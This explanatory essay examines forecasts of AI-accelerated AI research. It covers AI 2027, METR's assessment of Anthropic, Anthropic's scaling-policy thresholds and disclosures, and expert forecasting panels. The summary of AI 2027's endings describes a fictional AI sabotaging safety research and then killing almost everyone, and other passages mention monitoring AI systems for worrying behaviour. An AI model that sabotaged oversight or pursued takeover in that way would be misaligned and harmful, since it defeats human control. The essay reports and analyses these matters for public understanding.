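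The gap between the scenario and work inside companies is much larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that *AI 2027*'s task lengths, at an 80% success rate, are 111 times those that OpenAI reports for its own research and 114 times Google's. Most of this gap comes from the difference between benchmarks and everyday work. By Naam's figures, METR-style time horizons estimated from the same models' capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal ones. The scenario's time horizons are only about three times as long as those estimates, which is roughly six months of growth if time horizons double every four months. Naam's comparison is therefore a stronger objection to treating a benchmark time horizon as a measure of real research than to the scenario's forecast of the benchmark.

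### The surprise of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive.

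The change from behind schedule to ahead of it in three months may reflect different evidence rather than a sudden advance in AI research. In August, the forecasters relied on staff surveys, a developer trial and their own judgement. METR had since examined internal data and estimated the speed-up from the pace of model improvement.

All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task will arrive before 2028. One of their methods extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Another extends the uplift that staff report, which gives mid-2028.

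They also filtered the AI Futures Model's runs, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027. Filtering runs like this is a standard way to update a simulation, but it works badly when the observation was so unlikely. The few runs that remain need unusual inputs to match it, and if the real cause is something the model leaves out, those inputs will distort the rest of the run. In the median remaining run, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

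Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about what comes after it. The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superhuman expert in every field takes only more of the same research. People who expect that step to take longer usually think it requires data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect, and METR's findings at Anthropic should not change their minds.

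If growth in experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli also argues, the speed-up from AI was smaller than 1.7. It would be closer to what the August model predicted and a weaker reason to change the model's dates.

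## How AI companies report acceleration

Forecasters changed their predicted dates within days of METR's November assessment, which relied on data that only Anthropic could supply. Most evidence about acceleration also reaches the public through companies with an interest in the result.

An AI company has reasons to announce fast progress, such as raising money or arguing for regulation, and reasons to play it down, such as avoiding costly safeguards or keeping rivals from learning which methods work. At Anthropic, a high enough estimate of how much AI speeds up research triggers commitments in the company's own safety policy. Investors may see the same estimate as a reason to buy shares or as a risk, and legislators may decide that the industry needs new rules.

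### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "voluntary framework", lists levels of AI capability and what the company will do when its AI reaches each one. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, and in March 2025 it split that threshold in two. The lower one covered AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper one covered "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

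Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) shows how the company calculated the upper threshold. Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after the main training run were worth another threefold. These multiply to 35-fold a year. To cross the threshold, the world's most capable model had to gain two years of such growth in one year, or 35², roughly 1,000-fold.

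If compute had kept growing 4.2-fold, software would have had to improve nearly 300-fold in a year instead of 8.4-fold. That is about 2.7 times as many doublings in a year as before. But the numerical test covered only the size of the increase, so an enormous purchase of chips could also have met it.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out the lower threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month it rewrote the whole policy and set a new threshold, AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. It called the change minor, but by Greenblatt's preferred numbers, researchers would have to be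 more than five times as productive for the overall pace of progress to double.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the current threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of improvement, with several conditions:

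- Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.
- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough.

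The second condition excludes an acceleration that comes entirely from new chips. The 2025 version also counted a projected increase, as the last condition does. The current test is closer to what people worry about than a 1,000-fold increase was, but it leaves more to Anthropic's judgement.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed the upper threshold needed at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic thought it might need even stronger security, and expected to have to explain how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals.

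The current policy relies more on plans. Zinner describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' goals. It wants its internal testers to get better at bypassing its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. It plans to describe the results in its risk reports, which outsiders are to review.

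Anthropic keeps these plans separate from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Zinner's list of measures doesn't include a pause, though Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people. The post points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

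A company has a reason to interpret borderline evidence as falling short of a threshold when crossing it would force the company to do something expensive. If crossing mostly means continuing with existing plans and publishing reports, the company can more easily admit that it has crossed the threshold, but the admission protects people less.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but according to the post, the company was less confident than before, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

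In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Readers of that article could easily take the figure to mean researchers' output, but in April Anthropic had ruled out that reading for its threshold.

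METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that that version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of July 15 was low. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

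Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, since its estimate was 1.97. But readers couldn't tell from that wording that the estimate was so close to 2, and might well imagine 1.3 or 1.5. No method in this field can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If the uncertainty around 1.97 were as wide as the confidence interval that METR later gave for its main estimate, the true figure would have a roughly 45% chance of being above 2, though Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower those odds.

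In Anthropic's defence, "roughly two" might have produced headlines saying that AI had doubled the pace of progress, when Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up. It did believe that AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. The threshold also has conditions besides a ratio of 2. But Anthropic could have published its central estimate and explained why it thought those other conditions were not met. The sentence about plausibly exceeding 2 seems unlikely to have helped a competitor, so confidentiality does not easily explain why only METR got to read it.

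The next public figure was also a bound. In late September, Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. If this and the August figure of "less than 2" refer to the same quantity, an unchanged estimate of, for example, 1.97 would fit both. Outsiders could not tell from the two figures whether Anthropic's estimate had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

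### A declaration to investors

During these months, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which tells investors about a company's business and the risks it faces. It filed the public version on October 26. A company can be sued for omitting a serious risk from this document, so it has a strong reason to disclose acceleration if acceleration might be dangerous.

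Anthropic also uses acceleration as a selling point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the dangers and tried to sound like a normal company.

Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

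| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" its threshold. |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold. |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed only one model, while the later decision was about where Anthropic's research is heading.

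There are good reasons to act on a forecast. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmark scores show a steeper trend only after researchers have done the work that caused it. Anthropic had also failed to notice one acceleration until after it happened, so waiting for clear measurements could mean missing another.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

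Informed people disagree about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress, partly because the answer depends on which pace they compare that progress with. METR found that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, which suggests that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But its figures imply that progress was only about 1.7 times as fast as the pace without AI help, which falls short. Cotra, who describes the test as a comparison with the fastest earlier pace, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Someone who requires a doubling on both comparisons could conclude from the same report that it had not.

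Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed the company's safety publications but not its securities filings could have missed it. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

### What METR was allowed to publish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work under several agreements. METR drafted a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or cut any part of it. For the November assessment of acceleration, Anthropic could cut any nonpublic information, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

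| METR document | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions, conclusions unchanged |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

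Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal than the team behind the November assessment. The difference in redactions therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had become more secretive by November. Judging companies by how much they redact would favor those that show evaluators nothing, because they would have nothing to redact.

Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, though Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic also supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny.

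The agreement for the November assessment also let METR disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content. The missing material includes forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters a great deal for forecasts of the feedback loop, and without it readers must take METR's finding of no clear bottleneck on trust.

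According to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter. But other researchers could then have argued for a different interpretation, as Tadepalli did with the public evidence on compute.

### The case for confidentiality

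Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the safety policy, also called the details commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

If METR had published which parts of model training AI had sped up most, and how, competitors could have copied the methods. The whole industry would then have moved faster, leaving less time to make the systems safe, so people who worry about acceleration have their own reason to want such details kept secret. Without the right to redact, Anthropic might also have refused to share the data. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

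Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a rival. A training method clearly would, but it's less clear that a forecast of how good next year's models will be would help. A company about to sell shares does, however, have other reasons to be careful with forecasts.

Worry about rivals is also a reason not to publish the evidence, but a company could still show it to officials in private. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena evidence from Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed, and wants Congress to see the full report and whatever else the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about acceleration.

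Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the report. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions but refusing to supply the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

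Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. Byrne added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument, because White doesn't explain in the letter how a confidential copy would help rivals. There are possible objections to sharing one. Each new reader makes a leak more likely, and the members would need expert advice to interpret evidence that METR's and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about. They also couldn't quote the evidence in public when arguing for a law. These are reasons to limit who reads the report and to give those readers technical help, but they don't justify leaving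 METR as the only outside reader.

White also said that Amodei called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" because progress was accelerating, and mentioned Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. A company in that position gains if legislators believe that progress is accelerating, and loses if competitors learn how it is being accelerated. Publishing METR's conclusions without most of the evidence happens to suit both interests. That is a reason to want the evidence checked, but it doesn't suggest that the conclusions are wrong, since METR reached them itself and had expected to find less acceleration.

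### OpenAI's goals and dates

OpenAI has presented its progress mainly as milestones and counts of completed tasks. In September 2026 it reported that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November it reported the success rates of its coding agents.

Unlike Anthropic's filing, OpenAI's goal has a date, so people can ask in March 2028 whether OpenAI has achieved it. But OpenAI set the goal and will also judge whether it has met it. The milestones also don't indicate how much faster AI is improving. An automated intern could speed up a laboratory's overall progress by 10% or by 50%, depending on how much of the work it can do and how much compute is available for experiments.

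Meeting Anthropic's threshold sounds like a warning because the threshold is part of a safety policy, while meeting a research goal sounds like an achievement. One company could therefore alarm the public while another with equally capable systems impresses it. To compare the two, a government would need the same measurement from both, such as how fast their internal models improve, with each model dated from when staff could first use it. METR needed scores from unreleased models to make this measurement at Anthropic, and OpenAI would have to provide the same kind of scores.

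## How the AI 2027 authors wrote for several audiences

AI companies choose what to report with investors, competitors and regulators in mind, and independent forecasters have audiences too. *AI 2027* is the most widely read scenario of automated AI research. Kokotajlo's team has publicly explained many of its choices, so readers can often distinguish the team's stated intentions from critics' guesses about them.

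In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the AI 2027 team hoped to give other researchers a concrete story to dispute or build on. They also wanted to reach a wide audience, because people find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. In the scenario's foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their goal as "predictive accuracy" and say they are not recommending anything. These aims can conflict, because a story needs a date, a plot and an ending, and each makes the future look more certain than the forecasters believe it is.

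### Why the story is set in 2027

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The group now uses that term for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, which require it to keep noticing and correcting its own mistakes. Companies had done little training aimed at such tasks, so a few more tenfold increases in that training might be enough. Kokotajlo also couldn't find a benchmark on which the trend would reach the maximum score later than 2027.

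In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the main reason was a forecasting method that Lifland and a colleague were developing for one of the scenario's supplements. Lifland's median was 2031 by publication.

They kept the story in 2027 anyway. Lifland says moving it by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gave two reasons in *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and "it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo has since said the team would have rewritten the story if its modelling had made 2027 look implausible.

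The team also chose to present Kokotajlo's view rather than an average. One co-author said that giving one person the final say seemed better than forecasting by committee, but later thought that choosing a year between Kokotajlo's median and the others' would also have been reasonable. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario" for the team as a whole, meaning roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

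Some readers guessed that the team picked 2027 because an alarming date would spread further. The same co-author replied that this had not been an explicit consideration, but remembered giving some weight to telling people that things could change very soon. Another critic read the scenario as a version of OpenAI's business plan. Nothing the team has said supports that, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a public dispute.

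The team seems to have kept the date in AI 2027 mostly out of inertia. They set it more than a year before publication, when it was the lead author's median forecast, and did not think the later change in that forecast was worth a rewrite. At least one author was more comfortable keeping the date because they wanted to warn people.

### The most likely year and the middle year

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when a forecast is skewed, as forecasts of AGI usually are, because it could arrive decades later than expected but can't arrive decades earlier. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives these probabilities:

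| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% (2% a year) | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while being 70% confident that it will end without AGI. Shifting just three percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028 would make 2028 the most likely year, but the median would stay in 2029.

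Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for AGI peaks in 2028, but Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that it gives only a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that the forecaster has no idea when AGI will come, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks that conclusion undersells the forecast a little but is a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

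Writing a plot raises a similar problem. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next month will never include it, although it has about a two in three chance of happening at least once in three years. The team tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises. But any particular surprise is unlikely, so adding one gives critics something to attack. Lifland thinks the specific goals the story gives its AI systems are perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The team included them because a vaguer account would have been harder to test or dispute.

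### Two endings

The story splits into two endings late in 2027, after staff at the fictional leading company find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending they switch to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

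The team wrote the race ending first. As best Lifland remembers, they added the second ending for three reasons. They wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would separate it from failure, they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were, and showing both seemed likely to appeal to a wider range of audiences.

The AI 2027 team found the hopeful "slowdown" ending hard to write. They tried to write a version in which the world had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The published version therefore relies on luck, because the company has only a short lead over China and too little time to test whether its safety work has succeeded. The team considered the race ending more likely and would have preferred a much safer path than the slowdown, but readers who see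 the two endings side by side might think them equally likely or take the slowdown for the team's plan.

The second ending also did not show uncertainty about when AI would take over AI research. That happens before the two versions diverge in late 2027, so they give the same date for it and differ only in what follows.

### The prose and the supplements

Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. The other authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story". Lifland says Alexander spent much less time on the project than the rest of the team but probably contributed a lot to its success. Alexander also helped with publicity, and hoped a well-known name would get people to listen to Kokotajlo.

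One critic suspected that Alexander's rewriting had turned the rivalry with China into a thriller and obscured the message about safety. Alexander may well have made the rivalry more memorable, but he probably did not introduce it. He takes no credit for the forecast itself, and Lifland attributes much of the high-level narrative to Kokotajlo.

Alongside the story, the team published five research supplements, on timelines, takeoff speed, computing power, AI goals and security. The team used its computing power figures directly in the story, and early work on AI goals determined the fictional AI systems' goals. But it finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late and used them mainly to check and explain what it had already written, though the takeoff work did influence which milestones the story includes and how far apart they are.

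Readers who saw a story about 2027 alongside a simulation that gave about the same date could easily assume that the story came from the simulation. One reader said that most of the non-researchers they had spoken to were extremely surprised to learn that it hadn't. Kokotajlo replied that it would be wrong to call the supplements irrelevant, since the team had worked on them and the story in parallel for months and revised both. A defender of the scenario thought people should treat the timelines supplement as a check that the team's views did not contradict known trends, but conceded that parts of it may have seemed more objective than they were.

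A less friendly critic argued that the footnotes, statistics and long list of contributors made guesses look like serious academic work, and that no disclaimer could undo that impression. A co-author agreed that the timelines and takeoff forecasts involved a great deal of guesswork and should have carried a stronger warning. They lacked one partly because the co-author had worried that people outside the team's intellectual circle would read a prominent disclaimer and dismiss the work as useless, though the co-author considered it quite informative.

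This is the clearest documented case of the audience affecting the forecast, though it changed the caveats and not the numbers. The worry that readers would dismiss the forecast was reasonable, since some do dismiss forecasts that involve admitted guesswork. But corrections later moved one of the model's dates by more than two years, so readers who took the published graphs at face value most needed the warning.

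### Whether to warn early or late

After publication, readers argued about which year a public forecast should name. Some thought the team should have erred towards a later year, such as 2029 or 2030. They reasoned that most people would find even 2030 startlingly soon, so a later date would be almost as effective a warning and would keep the scenario relevant for longer. They also argued that if 2027 passed uneventfully, people would remember only that the forecasters had been wrong. Others replied that forecasters should warn people about a serious danger that could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%.

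The invented forecast in the table can show what each policy costs. Suppose officials aim to have safeguards ready by the start of whichever year the forecaster names:

| Year named | Chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards | Chance that the named year ends without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 70% |
| 2029 | 45% | 43% |
| 2040 | 83% | 15% |

If a forecaster names a year late enough that they are unlikely to be embarrassed, officials who treat it as a deadline will probably prepare too late. This is a reason to name an earlier year if being unprepared is far worse than being ready a few years too soon.

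But forecasters have a stronger reason for caution than fear of embarrassment. In this example, AGI arrives after 2027 in 70% of cases. If officials stop listening once 2027 has passed, they may be unprepared in those cases, even if AGI comes only a year or two later. An early date is therefore the better choice only if officials will still believe the forecaster after it turns out to be wrong.

Ord proposes giving a probability instead of naming one year. If a geologist tells a mayor that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor should prepare, and a quiet year wouldn't discredit the geologist. Likewise, "a 30% chance by the end of 2027" gives officials a reason to prepare, and an uneventful 2027 wouldn't prove it wrong. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors defended naming the most likely year, provided that it isn't at an extreme of the forecast and the forecaster is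 open about the choice. The team was open about it in a footnote, in Alexander's launch post and on social media, but it put the year in the title, which far more people see than a footnote.

### How officials and reporters read it

The website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. Lifland had put the chance of so much attention at about one in ten. Many readers focused on the date more than the team had expected, which Lifland attributes partly to the name. Lifland thinks the attention was good overall, because many people came to see that advanced AI could arrive quickly, but was disappointed that little good work built on the scenario. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but the entries were less exciting than it had hoped.

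The best-known official to have read *AI 2027* is US Vice President JD Vance. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not know, and worried that China would carry on if the United States stopped. One critic took this as proof that the scenario had failed, because Vance had come away thinking about an arms race. Another reader thought it a remarkable success that a vice president had not dismissed a pause. The second reading seems fairer, because American officials were competing with China over technology long before *AI 2027*. Vance was concerned with what China would do, not with whether the crisis would come in 2027 or 2030. One interview is weak evidence, but it suggests that the choice of year may matter less to officials than both sides of the dispute assume.

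Reporters cared a great deal about the year. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo had already explained the difference between the mode and the median to another New York Times journalist. That November, the AI 2027 team added a note to the foreword saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that their medians had been later than 2027.

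The note did not prevent more confusion. At the end of 2025, the group released a new model that gave later dates, and the press reported it as a retreat. A Guardian story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline for AI doom. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking when humanity would end.

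The forecasts really had moved later, as the group's own record of its median dates for AGI shows:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026, after the new model | December 2030 | January 2035 |

But several newspapers mistakenly compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median, as AI Futures Project complained. If 2027 means the middle of that year, the change to December 2030 looks like a delay of about three and a half years. Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two and a half years, and the most likely year by one or two. With the invented forecast, the same mistake would suggest a two-year delay even for someone who had not changed their mind.

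Some of the articles also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, because the model's website showed results for Lifland's inputs by default. The website labeled the inputs as Lifland's, but the group has since switched the default to those of Kokotajlo, whom journalists were more likely to write about. The group also accepted some of the blame for the other mistake, since it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode.

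This coverage supports those who wanted a later date. Ord expected the scenario to lose credibility if 2027 passed without incident, because so many outlets had reported an illustrative story as a sharp prediction. Reporters were already describing a retreat almost two years before the deadline. But a later date might not have helped much. Any date in a title encourages readers to compare it with later forecasts, and these forecasters had promised to keep changing theirs. When AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April 2026, it used the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

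By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues had headed an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If they are right, a scenario set in 2030 or 2031 would have led officials to think they had years longer than they did. Specialists still disagree about whether Lifland and colleagues are right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that other prominent commentators have also moved their dates earlier, but it devotes a section to the many sceptics. Tadepalli thinks people are changing their minds too quickly.

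The new headline has the old problem of being more definite than the forecast beneath it, in which the lowest estimate for AGI before 2028 is 35%. The forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, while the same post urges companies to pause or go much more slowly. If they heed the warning, 2027 could pass without an intelligence explosion for that reason, and many people would still count the forecast as a failure.

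### A plan for readers who may not listen

In July 2026 the group published another long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes what they think should happen rather than what they expect. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and verify that each is doing so, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the group deliberately gives its scenarios different default years because it is uncertain about the date. A later scenario used 2030, the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led that project, although Kokotajlo expected superintelligence sooner. The first scenario had also started from its lead author's median, which is further reason to doubt that the group picks the most alarming year.

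The year 2040 in the title is the result of a policy that no government has adopted, but someone who knew only the titles might now think that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

The group still wanted attention, and gave Axios' *First look* an early view of its new scenario. But it did not limit the plan to what governments seemed willing to accept. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending "what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. The team had to guess what officials would do in *AI 2027*, and predicted that the government would act unwisely. In the new scenario, the government does what the group recommends.

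This division of labour is sensible, because officials need to know both what is likely and what would help, and they would learn neither from a plan trimmed to suit current politics. But it makes the political steps the weakest part of the plan. Kokotajlo came to regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, and now thinks that serious regulation at home would probably be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely.

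The audience may also be less hostile than the group assumed. Soon after the scenario came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking that governments have the power to slow AI development and to coordinate its use internationally. Kokotajlo says OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition.

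## Expert panels and reports written for governments

Most officials learn about these forecasts from briefings and official reports, which quote small parts of longer studies. One forecast, based on 18 people's answers in 2025, appeared the next year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Eighteen forecasters and a threefold acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions from people, surveyed eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding forecasting records, such as finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run for US intelligence agencies.

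The main question was how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The forecasters gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

That test is very demanding. Anthropic has estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period. Six years at that rate would multiply it by 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, and the forecasters had to say whether this could happen in two years. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so if progress ran at only twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times the old pace in 2028.

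The forecast covers historical acceleration and counts hardware and software together. METR presented the acceleration as a possible result of automated research, but the question as worded would also count acceleration from buying enormous numbers of chips. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

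These are the median answers:

| | Eight AI forecasters | Ten superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

METR also asked how other possible signs of automation would affect the forecasts. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, would not have changed either group's forecast much, because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027. The AI forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

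METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap between the superforecasters and the AI forecasters shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but only because the superforecasters raise their estimate. The AI forecasters' median hardly changes, which is odd if the ability to do month-long research is what matters. They may have expected AI to acquire that ability anyway, or individual changes may have cancelled out in the median.

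The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The groups' forecasts for these events stayed far apart even when METR asked them to suppose that progress had become ten times as fast. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme effects.

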